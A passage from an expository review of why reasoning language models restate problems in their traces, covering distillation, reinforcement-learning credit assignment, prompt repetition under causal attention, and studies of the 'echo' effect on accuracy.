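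They were in the same position with OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. In their data, these three models average between 53 and 63 Read tokens, much like ordinary models, but these counts don't measure how often the models restate a problem in their hidden reasoning. Someone who could read only R1's reply about the robe would find one restatement of the problem and miss all the earlier ones. Summaries of hidden traces would probably not help much, since a good summary leaves out repetition.

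Researchers can still study newer open models. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) uses explicit traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-120B. During that work, the model behind DeepSeek's online service changed but kept its name. When the researchers reran 20 earlier prompts with the same settings, every trace was shorter, typically by a factor of four or five. If the restatements kept their length, their share of the trace would have risen by the same factor. A measurement made through an online service may therefore stop applying without notice.

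Labelling new traces has also become easier. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes a classifier, trained on the ThinkARM labels, that can sort the sentences of any trace into the same eight types. But its input is only the current sentence and the one before it, so it can't compare a sentence with the question and has to rely on wording such as "the problem says". It may miss restatements that a model phrases in its own way, such as gpt-oss's bare formula.

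## Does the behaviour come from reinforcement learning or from imitation?

The models whose restatements researchers have studied most closely learned the behaviour by imitating other models. Reinforcement learning may have started it in those other models, but the evidence for that is a handful of traces and a passing remark.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) observe in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning "often learn to repeat (parts of) the user's request". They mention this to motivate their own method and don't measure it. The paper also suggests that such training isn't necessary for the behaviour. When they asked models to think step by step, including the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, the reasoning often started by repeating part of the prompt.

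### Imitation is enough

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the main model in the echo study, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for two to three epochs on about 800,000 example responses. This kind of training raises the probability of every token in the examples, including those in an opening restatement, whether or not it helps with the answer.

Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, also learned from larger models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it first imitated responses that its teachers had written. It then wrote its own responses, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. This second phase looks more like reinforcement learning because the small model writes the text, but the training signal is the teacher's probabilities rather than whether the answer is right. If the teacher would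 probably have begun with "Okay, the problem asks", the student becomes more likely to begin that way, even on questions it gets wrong.

The amount of restatement carries over from teacher to student fairly closely. In the sentence labels of Li and colleagues, the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 414 tokens of restatement per olympiad problem at 1.5 billion parameters, 336 at 7 billion and 300 at 32 billion, close to R1's own 321 and far above the 41 of the ordinary Qwen-2.5-32B. Imitation therefore seems able to raise restatement about sevenfold by itself. (The comparison isn't quite before and after, because DeepSeek started from the base version of Qwen-2.5-32B and Li and colleagues measured an instruction-following one.)

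### What DeepSeek put into R1's starting data

R1 doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand curated traces, which it calls cold-start data, before the first round of reinforcement learning. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, when the company created this data it preferred a thinking process that "begins with comprehending the problem" and continues with detailed reasoning, reflection and verification.

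To produce the traces, DeepSeek sampled responses from R1-Zero, the model it had trained without example traces, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. A restatement in R1 could therefore come from R1-Zero's traces or from the rewriting.

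DeepSeek's examples repeat the problem, although "comprehending the problem" could mean analysing it instead. To get suitable responses to very simple sums, DeepSeek gave its DeepSeek-V3 model two samples to follow. In the first, the question is 5 + 4, and the reasoning opens with "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4". In the second, the question is 1 plus 2, and the reasoning opens with "I need to determine the sum of 1 and 2." Both samples restate the question again in the reply. Answering "what is 1 plus 2" doesn't require restating it, so the opening is a matter of format, at least in these samples.

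The later set of 800,000 examples, used for both R1 and the distilled models, continues the pattern. DeepSeek prints three of them: the problem about Sₙ, a programming exercise and a request for a short poem. All three traces open by restating the task. The company says the most important principle for the style of thinking in this set is to start from the user's whole situation and needs.

DeepSeek says it used cold-start data mainly for product reasons, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. It adds that R1's vivid reasoning patterns mostly reflect heuristics its engineers designed. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns. So phrases such as "Okay, so I've got this math problem here" probably owe a lot to the editing of the cold-start data.

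DeepSeek also reports that these traces made the model interpret requests more precisely, by bringing out format constraints and what the user wanted, but it gives no figures for this. The first intermediate version of R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions (71.7% against 46.6%), but lower on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition (59.0% against 77.9%). DeepSeek attributes the lower AIME score to the small size of the cold-start set. The scores reflect everything in that set, not only how its traces open, but they provide no evidence that the new style helped with competition mathematics.

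### Models trained without example traces

R1-Zero is better suited to testing for an effect of reinforcement learning, because it was prompted only to give its reasoning and an answer inside the right tags. In the trace that DeepSeek prints from an intermediate version, the model begins with "To solve the equation", copies √(a − √(a + x)) = x, and starts squaring both sides in the same sentence. This minimal restatement leaves out the condition that a is greater than 1 and the request for the sum of the real solutions. In the robe trace, by contrast, R1 copied the entire question before doing anything else.

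A single trace can't show how often R1-Zero restated problems. DeepSeek counted how often ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", appeared during training. Their frequency rose five- to sevenfold, but this count would not detect ordinary restatements.

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct comparison. Reinforcement learning, again without example traces, raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 from 2.08% to 37.08%. The paper prints responses from before and after training to the same problem, which asks for the smallest positive a such that all the roots of x³ + ax² + ax + 1 = 0 are real.

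The base model starts with "First, let's find the roots of the given cubic equation" and immediately considers possible rational roots. The trained model first restates the goal, the condition and the equation in full, and soon repeats that it has to find the smallest value of a. It reaches the right answer, 3.

This is the pattern we would expect if reinforcement learning taught restating, but the base model's mistake was an algebra error, not a failure to keep track of the question. It wrote that −1 is not a root, although −1 + a − a + 1 = 0 for every a. Factoring out that root reduces the problem to a quadratic. At the end of its response, the base model was still working towards the goal, which was to find the smallest a that would make all the roots real. The restatement and the better algebra both appeared after training, but one pair of responses can't show whether they are connected.

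The training prompt may also have contributed to the restating. Chen and colleagues compared two prompts and recommend the more detailed one, which lists "analyzing questions" as something the model should do while reasoning. If they used it for this model, some of the restating could be a response to that instruction. Like DeepSeek, they counted words associated with verification, reflection and correction, but not restatement. Some of those words appeared in the base model's responses before any reinforcement learning.

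Restatement could also come from pretraining, because base models learn from text in which people and other models solve problems. DeepSeek found that the web pages used to train R1-Zero's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Worked solutions often open with a restatement such as "To solve the equation...", so R1-Zero may have had the habit before reinforcement learning began, even though that stage used no example traces.

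### One weight for every token

Whether reinforcement learning would then strengthen, weaken or preserve the habit depends on how it assigns credit. In DeepSeek's procedure, every token in a trace gets the same weight, (reward − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the trace's group.

Suppose a model answers one question 8 times. It restates the question in 6 traces, and 3 of them reach the right answer. It skips the restatement in the other 2, and 1 of them is right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right trace (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong trace −1.

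The restatement receives the same weight as every other step in its trace, +1 if the trace succeeds and −1 if it fails. Of the 6 traces that restate the problem, 3 succeed and 3 fail, so their weights add up to 0. The 2 other traces also add up to 0, with one success and one failure. Training on this group therefore doesn't push the model to restate more or less often, and a useless habit can stay as frequent as it was before reinforcement learning.

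More generally, if N traces answer the same question and a share p of them restate it, the weights of the restating traces add up to

N × p(1 − p) × (s₁ − s₀) / σ

where s₁ is the success rate with a restatement, s₀ is the success rate without one, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, s₁ and s₀ are both one half, so the sum is zero. If 4 of the 6 restating traces had succeeded instead of 3, the sum would be about +0.52, and restating would become more likely.

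Filtering by correctness works in much the same way. DeepSeek obtained about 600,000 of its 800,000 fine-tuning examples by sampling several responses to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones. In the example, 6 of the 8 traces restate the question before filtering, and 3 of the 4 correct traces do, so the rate stays at 75%. A model trained on the filtered traces would learn to restate the question at that same rate.

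The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when nearly every trace restates the question, because there are few traces without a restatement to compare against. If the rate is 99%, there is about an 85% chance that all 16 traces in a group restate the question. Such a group can't change the rate in either direction, even if restating lowers accuracy. So if the cold-start data brought R1 close to 100%, reinforcement learning would have had little chance to remove the habit afterwards.

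Hao and colleagues write that the reason echoing emerges isn't fully understood. They hypothesize that it comes from a model's implicit need to ground its reasoning in the problem statement. Such a need could affect outcome-based training only through s₁ − s₀, with training making restatement more common where it accompanied right answers. But s₁ − s₀ can also be positive for other reasons.

### How a useless habit could spread

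A base model might sometimes answer like a textbook, restating the problem and then working through careful steps, and sometimes guess in a single line. The textbook style would succeed more often because of the steps, so training would make it more common, and restatements would spread with it. Comparing traces on the same question rules out the possibility that restatements are just more common on easier questions, but it doesn't separate the effect of a restatement from the effects of whatever else tends to accompany it.

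A reward unrelated to understanding the problem could also encourage a model to copy it. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language, to stop the model from mixing English and Chinese. If a trace had 900 English words out of 1,000, adding a 50-word copy of an English question would raise the share from 90% to about 90.5%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards magnifies even such a small difference when the traces are otherwise equally good. Nobody has shown that this happened in R1's training.

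A reward for length would have a stronger effect, since any additional text would increase it. Chen and colleagues tried a reward proportional to response length. Responses became longer, fewer finished within the limit, and accuracy fell. DeepSeek doesn't describe using such a reward for R1, so it can't explain R1's restatements.

Restating might also have helped at first and stopped helping later. A weak model may need a copy of the question to keep track of its conditions, then learn to take them directly from the input. In the formula, s₁ − s₀ is positive at first and p rises. Once s₁ − s₀ has fallen to zero, a reward for correct answers doesn't push p back down, because it doesn't penalize extra tokens. Some researchers call reasoning that persists in this way vestigial, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

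Given this argument, it is unsurprising that useless text persists in reasoning traces, but we can't tell from it which text is useless. If the echo is vestigial, meaning that it once helped but no longer does, it should become more common during training, and deleting it should lower accuracy at an early checkpoint but not at the last one. If it never helped, deleting it should not lower accuracy at either checkpoint. If it still helps, deleting it should lower accuracy at the last checkpoint too. Researchers could make this comparison with little more than the tools they already use, but they would need intermediate versions of a model, which developers seldom release.

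### Copying as part of a winning format

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided the uncertainty about inherited habits by training small models from scratch on open data. One of their datasets, TinyGSM, consists of 12.3 million word problems solved by short Python programs. Each program starts by copying the question into a docstring, which is text that describes the code without affecting what it does. In one example, a 47-word problem about buying oranges appears in full before the first line of arithmetic.

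Two other datasets present their solutions differently. OpenMathInstruct1 uses code with a short introduction, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose. In the examples that Zhao and colleagues show from these two, the solutions start without repeating the question.

After pretraining on all three, a model with 150 million parameters wrote solutions in a mixture of formats. Zhao and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Within the first pass over the questions, it was writing almost only TinyGSM-style programs. That format includes a copy of the question, so copying presumably became nearly universal too.

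By contrast, a model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data, switched to ordinary prose, although prose was its least common format at the start and its TinyGSM-style programs were initially more accurate. Copied docstrings presumably disappeared along with the programs. The same rewards and data thus seem to have made question-copying more common in one model and eliminated it in another, and there is no sign that the copying itself caused either outcome.

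Outcome-based reinforcement learning can make a behaviour dominant even when it is not the best one available. One small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial mixture hardly changed, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1 instead. That format was less accurate, and overall accuracy fell.

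To track style within a single format, the researchers also pretrained a small model on TinyGSM alone and monitored its outputs during reinforcement learning. They checked whether the docstring copied the question, whether the code contained comments, and which kind of quotation mark enclosed the docstring. These checks come closer to counting restatements across checkpoints than anything DeepSeek or Chen and colleagues report. The outputs increasingly followed TinyGSM's conventions as accuracy improved.

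Python accepts both kinds of quotation mark, so the choice can't affect a program's result. Yet the model went from using a mixture to using one kind consistently. By the calculation above, a feature unconnected to success should stay at its inherited rate. Perhaps one kind happened to appear in the more accurate programs. In any case, an increase in question-copying during reinforcement learning would be weak evidence that copying helps, because a detail that doesn't help can increase as well.

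Even the larger of these models is several hundred times smaller than R1, and models of both sizes wrote short solutions, in code or prose, rather than long traces. Zhao and colleagues mostly used PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second model to estimate a trace's expected reward instead of comparing the trace with others in a group. They found that the models also converged on one format with DeepSeek's group-based method, though training was less stable. The setting does resemble R1's in one important way, because training starts from a model that already has several ways to present a solution and rewards only the answer.

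But reinforcement learning probably does more than choose among ways of presenting an answer. Zhao and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models also improved on MATH-500 after training on GSM8K questions. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to classify the errors that disappeared, and misreadings of the question were among the most common, along with faulty algebra and logic. Restating the question could have prevented some of these misreadings, though the models may have avoided them in another way.

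### What survives when length has a price

Ordinary outcome-based training doesn't penalize useless text, so such text can persist. Training a model to use fewer tokens penalizes every sentence, so useless text should be among the first to disappear.

Li and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with three models of the same size trained to reason more briefly: L1, ThinkPrune, and a model by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette. The table gives average tokens per response on olympiad problems, with the change from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in brackets. Read is the label for restating, Verify for checking and Answer for stating the final result.

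| Model | Read | Verify | Answer | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 414 | 1,131 | 376 | 9,897 |
| L1 | 227 (−45%) | 170 (−85%) | 208 (−45%) | 2,437 (−75%) |
| ThinkPrune | 263 (−36%) | 339 (−70%) | 297 (−21%) | 4,054 (−59%) |
| Arora–Zanette | 272 (−34%) | 528 (−53%) | 246 (−35%) | 5,312 (−46%) |

Restatement shrinks in all three models, so some of it was evidently dispensable, but it shrinks much less than the response as a whole. If L1 had cut restatement in proportion to everything else, about 102 tokens would remain instead of 227. Li and colleagues label eight kinds of sentence, and Read and Answer lose the smallest share of their tokens under every method. A model can't earn its reward without stating an answer, yet in two of the three models restatement kept about as large a share of its tokens as the answer did.

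This suggests restating the problem has some value, because otherwise a model under pressure to save tokens could leave it out. Dropping L1's remaining restatement would shorten its average response by a further 9%.

Restatement may have survived for other reasons, though. A model can learn to omit something only if it sometimes omits it and does no worse. The amount of checking probably varies a lot from one trace to the next, which gives training many shorter traces to reinforce. If almost every trace opens with a restatement, there are few examples without one, and the p(1 − p) problem applies again. Checking also took up 1,131 tokens at the start, nearly three times as many as restatement, so shortening it was the quickest way to reduce the penalty.

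Some of the lost Read tokens were probably re-reading, which often accompanies checking and may have disappeared with it. The remaining tokens could be mostly the opening echo and the restatement in the reply to the user. DeepSeek's mathematics prompts averaged 122 tokens. If the olympiad problems are about as long, 227 tokens is enough for nearly two full copies, one in the trace and one in the reply. In that case, the penalty would have removed most of the re-reading and left the echo almost unchanged, either because the echo was useful or because the model had no opportunity during training to learn to omit it.

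The comparison is also imperfect because the three models with shorter outputs may not all have started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Some differences could therefore predate their training for brevity.

Leviathan and colleagues propose training a reasoning model on prompts that already contain the question twice, which could help separate these explanations. They expect that the model might learn not to repeat the question itself. Without a penalty on length, however, the model could keep repeating it out of habit even if the second copy in the prompt made this unnecessary. A better experiment would penalise length and train two otherwise identical models, one on single prompts and one on doubled prompts. If the model's repetition serves as a second reading of the question, it should shrink more in the model trained on doubled prompts, which already provide that second reading. If it is only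 a way of beginning the response, it should shrink equally in both models.

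## Why could reading a question twice help a language model?

Leviathan and colleagues assume in their training proposal that a second copy of the question in the prompt can have the same effect as a copy the model writes. Causal attention gives a reason to expect this. The assumption is easier to test than most claims about reasoning traces, because an experimenter can add a copy to any model's prompt without editing the model's own text.

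### What the options are missing

One example question asks which of four combinations is a mixture rather than a compound: oxygen and nitrogen in air, sodium and chlorine in salt, hydrogen and oxygen in water, or nitrogen and hydrogen in ammonia. Suppose the prompt lists these options before the question.

At each layer, the model computes an internal state for every token. Under causal attention, the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t:

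hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ)

When the options O come before the question, the model's states at the options depend only on O, so h_O = f(O). They would be the same if the question were which combination contains a metal. When the model encodes "sodium and chlorine in salt", it has no information about whether chemical bonds or metals will matter, and it can't revise those states after reading the question.

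The model can still answer, because the question's tokens and the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer, can attend to the options. But those few positions have to compare all four options with the question in a fixed number of layers, using representations of the options that weren't built for that comparison.

If the prompt contains the options and the question twice, in the order O, Q, O′, Q′, the states in the first copy don't change, but the states at the second set of options are h_O′ = f(O, Q, O′), so they can depend on the question. The model can then compute, at each option's tokens, whether that option is a mixture. It processes all the positions in a prompt in parallel, so it can make the four comparisons at once and only has to find the option that fits at the last token.

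If repetition helps because the second copy of the prompt can attend to the whole first copy, the gain should be largest when the options precede the question or a long list precedes a request for one item. The gain should be smaller when the question comes first, though not necessarily zero, because option A still can't attend to option B in a single reading. It should also shrink when the model writes out its reasoning, since every token of the reasoning comes after the prompt and can attend to all of it.

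### Tests of the argument

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options, about what the models scored with no passage.

The researchers also checked two other explanations. The models might have seen the second order less often in training, but five worked examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models might also have forgotten the options by the end of the passage, but they could repeat them slightly more accurately in the second order (94.7%) than in the first (93.5%).

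When Ok and Lee repeated only the options after the passage, accuracy rose by 8.2 points, recovering more than half of the loss. They also took the options' internal states from a run with the passage first and inserted them into a run with the passage last. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points without adding any tokens, so the content of those states matters as well as the number of positions.

A third intervention is harder to interpret. Blocking the options from attending to a passage placed before them lowered accuracy to 42.5%. That is 12 points lower than when the passage comes last, where the options can't attend to it either, so the block must have hurt accuracy in some other way too.

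Causal attention doesn't explain the whole pattern. None of the four options can attend to a passage that comes after them, yet the loss was 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A and only 9.9 when it was option D. A bias towards the last option would produce such a difference.

Models that can attend in both directions should lose little or nothing from the change of order. Flan-T5, which encodes the prompt in both directions, lost 2.3 points, and the text-diffusion model Dream lost almost nothing. FalconMamba-7B, which reads from left to right but doesn't use attention, lost 18.5 points. The limitation therefore seems to come from reading in one direction, whether or not the model uses attention.

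In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether the second copy of a sentence takes in later words. They used sets of three sentences that begin identically. Two of the sentences also end with the same meaning, and the third ends differently. On a single reading, the model's states for the shared beginning must be identical in all three. The researchers gave Mistral-7B each sentence twice and compared only the states for the beginning of the second copy. These were typically more similar for the two sentences with matching endings, so they must have contained information about the endings.

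Springer and colleagues repeated the input to get better embeddings for tasks such as search. This improved scores on a standard benchmark by more than 9% without further training, but by only about 0.7% after they had fine-tuned the model to produce embeddings. Fine-tuning may teach a model to collect the information it needs in other ways, and training a model to reason could do the same.

### Earlier attempts at asking twice

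*Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed repeating a question to improve reasoning, and it gave the same argument about causal attention. The prompt for its method, RE2, contains the question, the words "Read the question again:" and the question once more. When the models also reasoned step by step, RE2 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 78.8% to 80.6% for ChatGPT and from 49.7% to 56.7% for the base model Llama-2-70B.

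Part of ChatGPT's gain came from the cue "Read the question again". Without it, a second copy of the question raised accuracy only a third as much, to 79.4%. The cue in Echoic Prompting, Hao and colleagues' experiment with reinserted echoes, could have a similar effect.

Xu and colleagues also found that the share of attention going to the question during generation rose from 0.32 to 0.40 when the question was repeated. But repeating the question doubles the number of question tokens in the prompt, so we would expect some increase even if the model gained nothing from rereading.

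A year later, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) reported in *Asking Again and Again* that repetition made no significant difference. They gave five models questions from three reading-comprehension datasets, repeating each question one, three or five times. In their main setting, they put the passage first and repeated only the question after it. If the causal argument is right, repetition should help little here, because the question can already attend to the whole passage, and further copies don't let the passage attend to the question.

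They also placed the question both before and after the passage, which lets the model use the question when it encodes the passage. Compared with putting the question only after the passage, this changed accuracy by between −3 and +2 points, with no overall gain. This is a problem for a broad version of the argument. Perhaps having the question first matters little when the answer is a phrase the model can look up in the passage.

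In another setting, Shaier and colleagues left out the passage, so repeating the question repeated almost the whole prompt. This produced their largest increase, from 24% to 30% for Llama-3.1 on one dataset with five copies of the question. The increase wasn't statistically significant, and the largest model, DeepSeek-V3, didn't improve. The study used only 500 questions from each dataset, so it could easily have missed gains of one or two points.

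### 47 wins and no losses

Leviathan and colleagues repeated the entire prompt and told the models not to reason. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3. Each model took three multiple-choice benchmarks in two orders each, plus GSM8K, MATH and two tasks the researchers wrote, for a total of 70 tests across the seven models.

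Repetition won 47 of the 70 comparisons and lost none. A win means a significant improvement at p < 0.1 on McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that a model got right with one prompt and wrong with the other. The threshold is lenient, but if repetition made no difference, we would expect only about 7 significant results, around half of them losses.

The custom tasks showed the largest gains. In NameIndex, the model reads a list of 50 names and then gives the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. The question comes after the list, so the model can take the requested position into account only when it reads the second copy. In MiddleMatch, the model has to find the item between two others in a list with many repeats, and every model again improved substantially.

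Leviathan and colleagues designed these two tasks to show the benefit of repetition, so the results on them are weak evidence of how much it helps in ordinary use. The tasks account for 14 of the 70 tests. Even if repetition won all 14, it would still have won 33 of the other 56. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, repetition helped more when the options came before the question, as the causal argument predicts.

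Researchers tested whether the benefit of repeating the question came only from the longer prompt by replacing the second copy with periods and telling the model to ignore them. This didn't improve performance. The result is good evidence that the periods were no substitute for the question, but weaker evidence against the idea that extra computation helps in general, since Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped DeepSeek V3 solve equations.

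Whether filler tokens help depends on the filler and the model. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed different blocks of tokens after an image and a multiple-choice question, then made each model answer while attending only to the block and a short answer cue. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 32.2 points higher with a block of spaces than with the cue alone, so it must have stored information about the question in the spaces. A block of dots gave no gain. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, dots also helped (+31.7 points), and spaces slightly outperformed a copy of the question (+40.9 against +38.8).

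But a model doesn't necessarily use information stored in filler when it can attend to the whole prompt. When the researchers inserted spaces between two copies of the question in an ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged 68.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 68.8% without the spaces.

More copies aren't always better. Leviathan and colleagues found that three copies often did substantially better than two on their list tasks, but in Xu and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, accuracy peaked at two or three readings and then declined. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) found a similar rise and fall with single words. The average probability that Qwen2.5-14B gave a word in a new sentence fell from 0.22 after three copies of the word to 0.07 after thirty. Thirty copies is far more than anyone would use for a whole question, so this result is mainly a reason not to assume that each extra copy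 helps.

### Results on newer models

Leviathan and colleagues tested seven models in February and March 2025, all of which are now old. Gemini 3 Flash still had the underlying weakness with its thinking mode off, losing 11.8 points when Ok and Lee put the passage last.

In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated prompts for smaller open models and got less uniform results. Qwen2.5-3B's average over seven benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 68.5%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62.5% to 60.3%.

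*Replay Before You Reply* tests more recent models, but mostly on questions about images. Normally the image comes before the question, so its tokens can't attend to the question. Repeating both the image and the question raised the average scores of GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.1 to 1.7 points over 12 benchmarks. In three older families of open models, repeating only the text of the question raised scores by an average of 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 for repeating the image as well.

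### Why the gain shrinks when the model reasons

When Leviathan and colleagues asked their models to think step by step, repeating the question significantly improved performance in 5 of 28 tests, worsened it in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. We would expect about three significant results by chance alone, so this suggests a small benefit at most. They attribute this to the models restating the question themselves, which would already provide the second reading.

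That would be evidence that restatement is a working mechanism, but there are at least two other explanations. One is that reasoning leaves fewer errors to fix. McNemar's test is then based on fewer disagreements, so a real improvement can easily count as a tie.

*Replay Before You Reply* reports the effect of repeating the question for Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only model. Repetition improved scores by an average of 3.1 points when the model had to answer directly and 0.7 points when it was free to reason. The table also shows each gain as a share of the errors the model made without repetition.

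| Benchmark | Direct answer | Errors removed | Reasoning allowed | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 93.8% → 95.4% | 26% | 95.8% → 96.6% | 19% |
| GSM8K | 39.8% → 47.3% | 12% | 95.6% → 95.7% | 2% |
| MATH-500 | 40.0% → 44.4% | 7% | 80.2% → 81.6% | 7% |
| OlympiadBench | 20.5% → 22.2% | 2% | 48.4% → 49.1% | 1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.7% → 57.9% | 0.5% | 68.8% → 69.1% | 1% |

The share of errors that repetition removes falls sharply only on GSM8K. With reasoning, the model made about 58 errors on the benchmark's 1,319 questions. Removing 12% of them would have added 7 correct answers, but repetition added 1, and the difference could be chance. On MATH-500 with reasoning, the gain is also only 7 problems. These numbers are too small to settle why repetition helps less with reasoning, but most of the drop could be due to the model having fewer errors left to fix, even if reasoning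 doesn't replace the second copy.

Reasoning might also make repetition unnecessary even when it doesn't restate the question. A token in the middle of a calculation comes after the whole prompt, so it can attend to any fact the calculation requires. In the robe problem, a model that writes "half of 2 is 1" retrieves the 2 after it has read the question. Ok and Lee found that putting the passage last lowered scores by an average of 14.7 points without step-by-step reasoning and 7.5 points with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning reduced the loss from 11.8 to 2.0 points. They attribute this to the additional steps at which a model can compare the passage with the options, whether or not those steps repeat the prompt.

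Images offer a partial test, because a model can write out the question again but not the picture. Repeating the image and question raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score by 1.3 points when it answered directly and 1.4 when it could reason first. Being able to attend to the image while reasoning didn't reduce the benefit of a second copy, which favours the idea that reasoning makes repetition redundant only when the model writes out a copy itself. However, reasoning raised this model's average by only 4 points, compared with 27 for the text model, so it also left far more errors for repetition to fix. Qwen3.8-27B still gained 2.2 to 2.9 points at every reasoning setting, including one where it averaged over 4,200 tokens of output.

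Other results show that repeating the question can still help a model that writes out its reasoning, even on text problems. Llama-2-70B gained 7 points on GSM8K while reasoning. In tests by Widjaja and colleagues on the same problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 84.2% to 87.3%. It must have been writing out its working, since a model ten times its size scored only 39.8% without doing so. Weaker models may still benefit because they restate the question less, make poorer use of what they restate, or have more errors left to correct.

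Repeating the question in the prompt also doesn't seem to stop a model from restating it. Xu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's explanations reused more of the question's wording with RE2. Training on doubled prompts might change that.

Leviathan and colleagues favor the explanation that when a model restates the question in its response, a second copy in the prompt becomes redundant. An experimenter could test this by separating responses that restate the question from those that don't. If the explanation is right, repeating the prompt should still help on questions where the model normally starts calculating at once. If the model instead retrieves facts as it needs them, repetition should make little difference in either group. The groups would need to be matched for difficulty, and Leviathan and colleagues report only overall results.

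### A copy in the prompt and a copy in the trace

A causal model computes the same internal states for a given sequence of tokens whether it read them or wrote them. A model that repeats a question exactly therefore has the same opportunity to re-encode it as one given a second copy at the same place in the input. A model's restatement can differ from a supplied copy in how it gets there and what it contains.

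Repeating the question in the prompt is faster than having the model echo it, because the model processes prompt tokens in parallel but writes its output one token at a time. Leviathan and colleagues found no increase in response time except with very long prompts to the Claude models. Repetition still uses memory, because the model stores information about every token for later attention. In Widjaja and colleagues' tests, a full copy doubled both this memory and the computation needed to read the prompt. The attention part of that computation quadruples, since there are twice as many tokens and each can attend to about twice as many others on average, but it is a small share of the total for a short prompt.

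To add less text to the prompt, they repeated only about 15% of the tokens, those that a small added network scored as hardest to predict from the preceding text. An instruction before the repeated tokens told the model to pay attention to them. Qwen2.5-3B then averaged 68.3%, almost the same as with a full copy. So most of the benefit may come from repeating a few details, although the instruction could account for some of it.

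A model that writes its own copy can also choose which details to include, after reading the whole problem. This selection matters more as prompts get longer, but models still copy a great deal. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how many of the three-token sequences in reasoning traces also appeared in the prompt (tokens are words or word pieces). For Qwen-3.5-Plus, the share rose from 41.5% with prompts of about 8,000 tokens to 70.8% with prompts of about 64,000. Some of this overlap is shared vocabulary, but in another Qwen model's traces, more than half of all ten-token sequences appeared word for word in the prompt when prompts were longest.

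An automatic copy in the prompt is also exact, so it can't drop the word "unique" as the opening paraphrase did in DeepSeek's problem about Sₙ. But it keeps any ambiguity in the question, such as "half that much" in the robe problem, so prompt repetition tests re-encoding but not interpretation.

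## Do answers improve when the model restates the problem?

Repeating the question in the prompt gives the model a copy it didn't write, so we need separate evidence on whether the model's own restatement, or echo, improves its answers. Most of the existing evidence comes from Hao and colleagues' poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They compared traces with and without an echo, measured how removing the opening changes a trace's probability, sent failed traces back to the question, and fine-tuned models on solutions with and without echoes.

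They conclude that the echo is a "beneficial cognitive primitive". Nearly all their results favor this conclusion, but most would probably look much the same if the echo did nothing. The best evidence comes from the fine-tuning, where two of three models gained about 3 percentage points on GSM8K from training on echoes, but the two training sets differ in more than the echo. As of December 2026, no other group seems to have repeated the experiments.

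### Traces that echo and traces that don't

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 1,319 GSM8K questions. It got 628 of 985 right (63.8%) when its trace opened with an echo, and 191 of 334 (57.2%) when the detector found no echo. If echoing had nothing to do with accuracy, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The true difference could plausibly be from half a percentage point to 13 percentage points.

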